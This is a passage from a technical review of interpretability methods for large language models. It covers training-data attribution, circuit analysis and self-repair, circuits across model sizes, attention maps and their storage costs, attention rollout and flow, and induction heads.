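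Influence was also spread across many training sequences. An extra copy of a sequence rarely raised the log-probability of an answer by more than 0.1, which makes the answer about 10% more probable. A sequence had almost no influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

The comparison between large and small models is suggestive, but nobody checked the estimates for the 52-billion-parameter model. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model. They compared its estimates with the restricted response that Bae and colleagues described, not with the results of retraining. They also excluded sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. This may have removed errors, but it also makes the published examples look more sensible than the raw rankings.

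### Do the scores predict retraining?

Doubts about influence functions predate their use on language models. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow image classifiers but often wrong for deep and wide ones. The cause of these failures was unclear, so Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the experiments and their metrics in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues report poor results in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence functions, because a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

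Researchers can check influence scores directly on a small model. They retrain the model many times on different subsets of the data, predict each outcome by adding up the influence scores, and calculate the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, did this with 400 fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 and 50 test texts.

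| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The methods practical for large models performed worst, even on a small model. MAGIC is accurate because it differentiates through the whole training run, but each test example needs a forward and backward pass through training (*MAGIC*, 2025). Explaining one answer from a pretrained model would therefore take at least as much compute as training the model. The scores also apply only to the training run that produced them (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026), and the ranking may change with another random seed.

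Fine-tuning runs are short enough for MAGIC even on larger models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity, training only a small set of added weights. They then retrained it without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%.

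Another way to test attribution methods is to teach a model invented facts, because the documents that taught them are known. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on such facts and measured what share of the documents that taught a fact each method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked 70% of these documents at the top. With 50 documents per fact, it ranked 45% there, and the share for TRAK, another gradient method, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

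Some of this decline may be correct, because each of 50 interchangeable documents should get a low score, just as interchangeable heads or words do. But Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the calculation. The usual loss gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. At *p* = 0.99 the gradient is almost zero, so the word that states the fact may contribute almost nothing to the score once the model has learned the fact. Removing the 1 − *p* factor and scoring each document by its top few tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

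Long documents cause a similar problem when researchers act on the scores. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues in which dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced a 160-million-parameter model's toxicity by at most 10%. Suppressing selected tokens during training instead cut toxicity to between a tenth and a quarter of its original level, in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

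### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues searched the whole corpus rather than a sample. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient for each of the 365 million passages to 65,536 numbers and stores them in an 87-terabyte index. For each new query, it computes only the query's gradient and compares it with the index. They compared the results for 5,415 factual questions with those of BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

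BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, placing one in its top ten for 84.5% of questions, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83. For example, one of TrackStar's top results for a question about a man's native language said that he was born in Amsterdam but did not mention a language.

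The extra training step is a real intervention on a large model, but it measures the effect of repeating a passage at the end of training. If the model learned a fact from that passage early on, repeating the passage may have no further effect. The test therefore can't show which passages the answer originally depended on.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, came closer to the original question by pretraining GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with the relevant sentences and once without. They kept only the test items that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, then examined the ten most influential sentences for each item. For the grammar rule that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", up to 86% of these sentences contained the relevant construction. For facts, at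 most 35% mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France.

That low figure partly reflects the counting method. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two entities. These counted as misses, but the filter had removed many such sentences too, so some of them may have helped the model learn the fact. The experiment also shows only that the removed sentences mattered as a group, not whether the scores rank them correctly.

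Model size alone no longer prevents attribution to training data. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics cards, but each run of this speed test scored only 512 training sequences. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. That study also searched only a small subset of the corpus. Chang and colleagues searched a complete corpus, but their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

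### Matching text instead

Searching for the model's words in the training data is far easier, and it doesn't depend on the size of the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens. It finds the longest passages of an output that occur word for word in the corpus, then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. The search relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons, because each comparison halves the part of the list left to search.

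An exact match between a model's answer and its training data proves that the text was in the data, which helps in checking whether the model has reproduced a source. It does not prove that the model would have answered differently without that source, because a common phrase may occur in thousands of documents and the model might have produced it without seeing any particular one.

Exact matching can also miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, and for snippets longer than 15 tokens the tool ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. The stories from which a model learned to answer "Mary" would be even harder to find by exact matching, since most of them probably involve other people and other gifts.

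## Is model size itself what makes interventions hard to interpret?

Limited computing power has restricted most of the methods so far, from patching every neuron to retraining a model with one story removed from its training data. Even if unlimited computing power let researchers measure the exact effect of changing any part of a large model, the measurements would explain the model only if someone could interpret them. Researchers disagree about whether interpretation gets harder as models grow.

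### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 questions on subjects from school biology to accounting. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to give the right letter. The researchers also scored three sizes of the model on whether each gave the highest probability to the text of the correct answer.

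| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model seems to have learned a few of the answers but can't convert them into letters. It also failed on questions that required no knowledge, only finding which of four options matched a given string. Studying this skill in the Chinchilla family therefore required the largest model.

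Answering multiple-choice questions doesn't necessarily require 70 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues think the skill probably appeared only in the largest model because such questions are rare in the training data. The benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published two years later includes multiple-choice questions for models with at most 8 billion parameters.

To find the components that produce the letter, the researchers began with logit attribution. Each component adds its output to the running sum, so a single forward pass is enough to calculate its direct effect, which is how much it contributed directly to each letter's score. Suppose a head adds 0.9 to the score for A and 0.1 to each of the other three. Subtracting its average over the four letters, 0.3, gives a net direct effect on A of 0.6. A head that adds the same amount to all four letters has a net direct effect of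 zero, even if it is the reason the model answers with a letter at all.

Across 128 questions from six subjects that Chinchilla handles well, 45 of its 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. When Lieberum and colleagues patched all 45 at once with activations from another question, Chinchilla mostly gave the correct letter for that other question. This confirms that the 45 components carry the answer, but the test is fairly easy to pass because they act near the end of the computation. Chinchilla determines which answer is right in earlier steps, most of which the researchers left to future work.

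Patching the components one at a time measures each component's total effect, which includes the reactions of all later components. These results were less clear. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. One head had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, because it collected information from the text of the right answer and passed it to the heads that pick the letter. When the right letter was B, almost all of the 45 components had negative total effects, which the researchers also could not explain.

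### What does an important head represent?

Lieberum and colleagues were most interested in the heads they called "correct letter" heads. At the end of the prompt, these heads place most of their attention weight on the letter of the right answer and raise that letter's score. They find the letter by comparing a query vector at the end of the prompt with a key vector at each of the four letters. Each vector has 128 entries, but the researchers compressed the part that distinguishes the letters to three dimensions without harming performance.

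The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encode a place in a list, such as "second item", and tested the guess by changing the prompts. Replacing line breaks with semicolons or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, patching in the heads' compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads therefore seem to represent partly a place in a list and partly the specific letters A to D. They also tried numbers as labels, but Chinchilla itself did badly on those prompts.

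All these experiments ran on a model with 70 billion parameters, so computing limits do not explain why the account of the heads is incomplete, and it isn't clear that size does either. According to Lieberum and colleagues, earlier circuit studies usually traced where information flows and paid less attention to what the information is. Few circuits in small models had therefore been tested with anything like the random letters, and some might have failed too. The smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task, so they can't serve as a comparison.

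### When removing an important head changes little

Lieberum and colleagues suspected that some of their confusing total effects came from self-repair, in which later components compensate for one that a researcher has removed or altered. Wang and colleagues had already seen this in GPT-2 small. When they disabled the name mover heads, other heads copied the name instead.

Suppose an important head adds 1.0 to the score for "Mary". A second head could do the same job but adds only 0.1 while the first is working. A late layer subtracts 0.4 because the score is already high.

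| Contribution to the score for "Mary" | Important head intact | Important head removed |
|---|---|---|
| Important head | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second head | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Late layer | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Rest of the network | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Removing the head takes away a contribution of 1.0, but the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

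self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect = −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7

The fall of 0.3 shows how the network behaves without the head, which is different from what the head does while it is there. A researcher who saw only that number might conclude that the head hardly matters. More computing power would not change the number, because the measurement is already exact.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, replacing the output of layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer,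 lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in how the later layers reacted.

Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that still work when damaged.

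Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They found self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, but it was erratic: the network might make up for most of a head's contribution at one token and very little at another. Sometimes the score for the right token was higher after the removal than before.

Some of this repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before it calculates the scores, the network divides the running sum by a measure of the sum's overall size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. For a head with no other components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

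change in score = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect

Here *S* is the divisor before the removal and *S′* is the divisor after it. If the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is removed, normalisation makes up for about 30% of its direct effect on the tokens where it matters most. They consider this a rough average, calculated after capping each token's figure between 0% and 100%. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. Some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment, because removing a head can put the network into a state that never occurs on real text. Replacing the head's output with zeros tends to disturb the normalisation most.

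McGrath and colleagues tested for self-repair in only one model size. Rushing and Nanda found it in several sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, but don't report a trend, so neither study shows that it gets worse as models grow. GPT-2 small also has it, so working on a small model doesn't avoid the problem.

Rushing and Nanda also think that searches for circuits can often work despite self-repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and the repair is usually incomplete, so a search will probably still find an important head after self-repair hides part of its measured effect. Errors are more likely for moderately important heads.

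### More than one circuit can fit

Even if later components never reacted to a change, exact interventions might not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that every possible circuit could be tested, so computing power was hardly a constraint. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

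The researchers found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to describe the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, 536 descriptions fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543.

There are so many explanations partly because XOR can be built in several ways. "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same answers through different steps. One neuron can also fit more than one description. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "A or B" if anything above 0.5 counts as "on", and "A and B" if the cut-off is 1.5. Both descriptions are right for every input, but they imply different accounts of what the later neurons do.

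Starting from a proposed algorithm, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca, can still leave more than one explanation that fits the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR on the same network, and both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Between them, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

The number of explanations also grew quickly with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Some growth is expected, because the number of connections rises from 10 to 40, which raises the number of possible subsets of connections from about a thousand to about a trillion.

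Language models are much larger still, but they also learn many tasks at once, which may counteract the effect of size. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates together, they found fewer explanations per gate, at least up to four gates. They did not test language models. Their largest network distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

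Some of these circuits are probably poor explanations, because the test only required each circuit to compute the right answer by itself, and the full network may not rely on a circuit that can do so. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring evidence that the parts left out make no causal difference, but they doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough. A researcher who only wants to predict what happens when a component changes can use any circuit that predicts it well. The choice matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs.

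### The same circuit in models of different sizes

People who blame size usually argue that larger models have more components that can do the same job and spread each computation over more of them. One way to test this is to follow one behaviour across models that differ in size but share a design and training data. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied four tasks, including the sentences about Mary and John. For each model and task, they used gradient estimates to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

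The Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters completed the sentences about Mary and John using the same three main steps as GPT-2 small, with minor differences. For example, the smallest of these models completed them without one type of head that detects repeated names. Pythia also differed in its copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2 small these heads lowered the score of the right name, while in Pythia they lowered the score of the wrong one.

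Larger models tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. This supports the idea that computation becomes more spread out as models grow, but larger models also have more components in total. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads and Pythia-160M has 144, so a circuit can gain heads and still be a smaller share of the network.

Larger models were easier to study in one respect, because their circuits tended to change less during training. In Pythia-160M, one head acted as a name mover and then abruptly stopped, and others took its place with no loss in performance. A list of important heads in that model could therefore become outdated with further training, even though the algorithm stayed the same.

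All four tasks were simple enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more kinds of algorithms, so their results may not extend to abilities that only large models have. They also studied only one model family and left its two largest models out of the circuit analysis to save computation.

### Does the design of attention matter more than size?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of a model's attention layers is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated its circuits are. In the standard design, which Pythia uses, each head computes its own keys and values. The values are the information the head moves between tokens. In grouped query attention, which the Qwen2.5 models use, several heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads and four sets of keys and values, so seven heads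 share each set. Most leading models share keys and values in a similar way to save memory.

Venkatesh compared three models from each family on three tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, random sequences in which a token recurs and the model has to repeat what followed it earlier, and simple facts. The table shows how many attention heads had to be removed, one after another, before performance fell by 80%. The last column uses only facts that all three models in a family could recall.

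| Model | Mary and John | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Within each family, the counts don't rise steadily with size. This is useful evidence against the idea that larger models must have more diffuse circuits, although three models per family is a small sample. Some of the counts are hard to interpret. Pythia-160M couldn't do the repeated sequences, and its count for facts covers 135 of its 144 heads, too many to call a circuit. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the facts its family shared but only four on a longer list of facts that it knew. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper reports eight removals for facts in the text but one in the table.

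The comparison between Pythia and Qwen2.5 is weaker evidence about attention design. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenization and training procedure. The factual prompts differed too, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions for Qwen2.5.

The removals also differ in how many heads they affect. Disabling one shared set of values in Qwen2.5-7B affects seven heads, while removing a head in Pythia affects only that one. So six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could disable as many as 42 heads, more than the 28 disabled in Pythia-6.9B.

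The location of the most important heads also makes interventions hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most important head is in layer 0, the first layer, both for the sentences about Mary and John and for facts. These tasks have little in common, but everything the network computes later depends on its first layer. Removing a head there may damage the input to the rest of the model, so the head's importance doesn't show that it is the mechanism for either task.

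Venkatesh checked that removing a random head from a middle layer caused no damage. This shows that not every removal is harmful, but not whether the first-layer head serves one task or all tasks. A better check is to remove the first-layer head and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting unrelated text. If it gets much worse at this too, the head isn't specific to names or facts.

This objection doesn't apply to every result. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the decisive head for Mary and John is in the last layer. For the repeated sequences, Venkatesh scored heads by how much attention they gave the relevant earlier token, which makes it less likely that a general-purpose head would rank first. The gap between the families on that task (two to six removals versus 22 to 28) is probably the best support for the claim about attention design, although sharing could explain some of it.

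Tigges and colleagues found that the circuit for Mary and John grew with model size, while Venkatesh found that the number of removals in the Pythia models did not. These results are compatible because Tigges and colleagues counted the components needed to keep most of the performance, and Venkatesh counted the removals needed to destroy it. A circuit can gain components without becoming harder to break. For example, if ten heads each depend on the one before, keeping the behaviour takes all ten, but removing any one destroys it.

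Researchers would need models of several sizes, trained on the same data with and without shared keys and values, to separate the effects of design from those of size. Venkatesh agrees that the claim about attention needs such matched models. If sharing did concentrate circuits, researchers would have fewer heads to examine, but they would still have to work out what those heads represent. Lieberum and colleagues found the heads in Chinchilla that pick the answer letter, but tests with random labels showed that their description of those heads was incomplete.

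## What does an attention map record, and what does it cost to read one in a large model?

Lieberum and colleagues described Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads partly by where they place their attention weight. Attention maps record this information, and a transformer computes them every time it runs. Reading a map takes no extra forward passes or gradients, so it avoids the added computation of patching and retraining. But a large model has thousands of heads, each with its own map, and the size of each map grows with the square of the prompt's length.

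### From vectors to a map

At each token, an attention head multiplies the running sum by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, define the head's output as

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*dₖ*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, with one row per token, and *dₖ* is the number of entries in a key. The softmax part is the attention map.

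Take the text "Mary met John" and a head whose queries and keys have four entries (real heads often have 64 or 128). At "John", the calculation runs as follows:

1. Multiply the query at "John", (2, 0, 2, 0), by each key. The keys are (2, 0, 0, 0) for "Mary", (0, 1, 0, 1) for "met" and (1, 0, 0, 0) for "John", so the dot products are 4, 0 and 2.
2. Divide by √4, which gives scores of 2, 0 and 1.
3. Apply the softmax: raise *e* to each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divide by the total. The weights are 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245.
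4. Mix the values in those proportions. If the values are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4), the mixture is (2.66, 1.16).

Another learned matrix converts the mixture to the size of the running sum, and the head adds the result.

Step 2 divides the scores because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Large scores put almost all the weight on one token, and this saturation makes attribution patching underestimate some heads.

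A language model also sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so that its weight is zero. If the query at "met" is (0, 2, 0, 0), the whole map is

| Weights used at | on "Mary" | on "met" | on "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "met" | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 |
| "John" | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

Each row lists the mixing proportions at one token, for one head in one layer. The 0.665 means that the value vector from "Mary" makes up about two thirds of the mixture at "John", but the map does not show what that vector contains. In later layers, a word's position is a poor guide to content, because the running sum at "John" includes whatever earlier heads moved there from "Mary" and "met". A head that attends to "John" may therefore be picking up information about Mary.

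Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability only as a possible "side benefit" of their design. They looked at some attention maps and thought that many heads followed the structure of the sentence.

### Storing the maps

Storing every map takes

bytes = 2 × number of heads × (number of tokens)²

at two bytes per weight. For a model with 5,120 heads, as in Chinchilla, this gives

| Tokens in the prompt | All maps | Last token's rows only |
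|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11 GB | 10 MB |
| 131,072 | 176 TB | 1.3 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 11,300 TB | 11 GB |

Chinchilla's parameters take 140 GB at the same precision. The maps for a short prompt are small compared with the model, but those for a prompt of 131,072 tokens are more than a thousand times its size. Leaving out the attention weights that are always zero would halve the figures in the middle column.

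The last token's rows are much smaller than the full maps, and they are often the ones of interest because the model predicts the next word from that position. But they omit what the heads did at earlier tokens and cover only one predicted word. Storing these rows for every token of a 1,000-token answer to the 131,072-token prompt would take about 1.3 TB.

Modern software avoids storing the maps. A graphics card has a large main memory and a small, much faster one next to its processors. The A100 card used in *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) has 40 to 80 GB of main memory and 192 KB of fast memory per processor. A standard implementation writes the whole map to main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention is a fused kernel, a single program that does all the steps together. It loads a block of keys and values into the fast memory, updates the mixture, and discards that block's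 weights.

The softmax divides by a total over the whole row, but FlashAttention can process the row in blocks by keeping a running total and correcting the mixture as it goes. If the first block contains "Mary" and "met", their provisional weights at "John" are 0.881 and 0.119. When the next block adds "John", the program multiplies the mixture so far by 0.755, and the weight on "Mary" becomes 0.665, as before. The output is exact, and the extra memory grows with the number of tokens instead of its square.

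On GPT-2 medium, this cut main-memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though recomputing the weights in the backward pass adds arithmetic. Newer kernels keep the same approach. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that saves one number per row for the backward pass, the inverse of the softmax total.

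So the model does compute its maps, but only in fragments that exist briefly. To see a full map, a researcher can switch to the slower standard implementation, or save the queries and keys and recompute the maps of selected heads later. Saving the queries and keys is usually better for long prompts. With 128 entries per vector, those of one head take up 67 MB at 131,072 tokens, compared with 34 GB for its map, and recomputing the map takes a few milliseconds on the hardware assumed earlier.

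Neither option works for a commercial model that researchers can reach only through its public service.

### Layers that have no map

The cost of comparing every token with every earlier one has also led developers to replace attention in most layers of some large models. The simplest form of linear attention keeps one matrix *S* as a memory. At each token, it updates the memory and reads from it:

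*S* ← *S* + *vk*ᵀ, output = *Sq*

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value at that token. *S* stays the same size however long the text is, and the layer never compares the query with each earlier key. State-space layers such as Mamba-2 also carry a fixed-size state forward. Expanding the equation gives a coefficient, *k* · *q*, for each earlier token, but these coefficients can be negative and need not add up to one. The versions in current models also fade or overwrite old entries, which complicates the calculation.

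| Model | Parameters | Layers | Layers with an attention map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, largest version | 397 billion | 60 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6 billion | 52 | 6 |

The Qwen figures come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and the layer counts for Kimi K3 come from Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the layer counts for Nemotron 3 Nano. Of that model's 52 layers, 23 work on one token at a time. The other 29 move information between tokens, and 6 of them have attention maps. NVIDIA's much larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 550 billion parameters, also combines Mamba and attention layers. NVIDIA's overview of the family, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), says these models include only a "select few" attention layers.

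In such models, a complete set of attention maps covers fewer than half of the places where information moves between tokens. A map may show that no head attended to a name, even though a linear layer had already passed information about the name to later tokens.

According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps the 69 linear-attention layers of Kimi K3 and makes the other 24 attention layers sparse. In each sparse layer, a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for each query, and the heads attend only to these. K3 has a context of a million tokens (Kimi, 2026), and 2,048 positions are 0.2% of a prompt that long. Sparse maps are easier to store, but a zero in one may only mean that the indexer excluded the token before any head could weigh it.

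These difficulties don't rule out studying the newer layers. Singh (2026) scores 21 designs for interpretability in the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal*, and notes that a low score may only reflect a lack of tools. The scores are one person's estimates, but this point seems right.

### Combining the layers

Even a model with maps in every layer has too many for anyone to read. One response is to combine them into a single set of weights on the input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do this. Both average the heads in each layer and then allow for the running sum:

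*A* = 0.5 × averaged map + 0.5 × identity matrix

The identity matrix represents each token keeping the information it already had. The equal split is an assumption, since a layer may add more or less information than the token already had.

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from layer to layer. Suppose the map for "Mary met John" above is the average for the first of two layers. In the second layer, the average weights at "John" are 0.10 on "Mary", 0.80 on "met" and 0.10 on "John". After the adjustment, the second layer's row is (0.05, 0.40, 0.55). Information from "Mary" can arrive through any of the three positions, so its total weight is

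0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.134 + 0.55 × 0.333 ≈ 0.29

The second factor in each product is the adjusted weight on "Mary" at that position in the first layer.

Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so adding up the paths from "Mary" gives a flow of 0.05 + 0.134 + 0.333 ≈ 0.52. In deeper networks, paths share pipes, so finding the maximum flow takes a special algorithm.

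| Weights at "John" | "Mary" | "met" | "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer's map alone | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Flow | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Rollout ranks "met" first and flow ranks it last, although both start from the same maps. The flow values don't add up to one, because flow computes each token's maximum separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small transformer with six layers of eight heads, which predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared the weights with a form of erasure that replaces one word at a time with an "unknown" token. The rank correlations over 2,000 sentences were:

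| Weights from | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's own map | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Combining layers clearly helped here, but the advantage almost disappeared on a larger model that classifies film reviews. For this model, the standard was gradients, and the last-layer correlations with them were 0.09 for the raw map, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

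Rollout has a further problem in current language models, which use a mask to stop each token from attending to later ones. The network in the main test had no mask, so every token could attend to every other. With a mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. If 20 layers all had the first map above, rollout would give "Mary" 99% of the credit at "John". Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend normalising for how many tokens each position can attend to.

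*AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on models with a mask and found large artefacts at the last two patches of an image. On a question-answering dataset, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. The comparison comes from the paper that proposes the competing method, but the paper also points out that rollout ignores the model's output probabilities, which no tuning would fix. Two possible answers to the same prompt would therefore get the same explanation unless someone appends each answer to the text.

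According to Abnar and Zuidema, computation scales as *d* × *n*² for rollout and *d*² × *n*⁴ for flow, where *d* is the number of layers and *n* the number of tokens. The rollout figure holds for one token's row; multiplying whole maps in the ordinary way takes *n*³ steps per layer. By the two scaling formulas, going from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens multiplies the computation by about 16,000 for rollout and 268 million for flow. *AtMan* rules out flow for large language models because it requires too much computation.

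Rollout is practical to compute in a large model, but it loses a lot of information by averaging each layer's heads. If one of a layer's 64 heads puts 0.96 of its weight on the decisive word and the others ignore that word, the average is 0.015. Rollout also needs a matrix for every layer that moves information, and 45 of the 60 layers in the largest Qwen3.5 model have no such matrix. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes the result as propagation within the rollout calculation, not as the way the model's internal vectors change.

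### Choosing heads by their pattern

The other response is to keep the heads separate and look only at those whose maps match a known pattern. A program can score thousands of heads, which leaves a person with a few dozen maps to read.

Induction heads continue a pattern that has occurred before. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, an induction head at the second "Mary" attends to "Smith" and makes it more probable as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls the first step prefix matching and the second copying. An attention map shows only the prefix matching. A head's prefix-matching score is the average weight it puts on the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and researchers often measure it on repeated sequences of random tokens.

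*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used these scores to choose which heads to test. Removing the top 1% or 3% of heads made the models worse at learning from examples in the prompt. Blocking only the induction pattern in those heads, and leaving the rest of each head intact, hurt performance about as much or more. The second test is more informative because it shows that the particular weights in the map matter, not just the heads.

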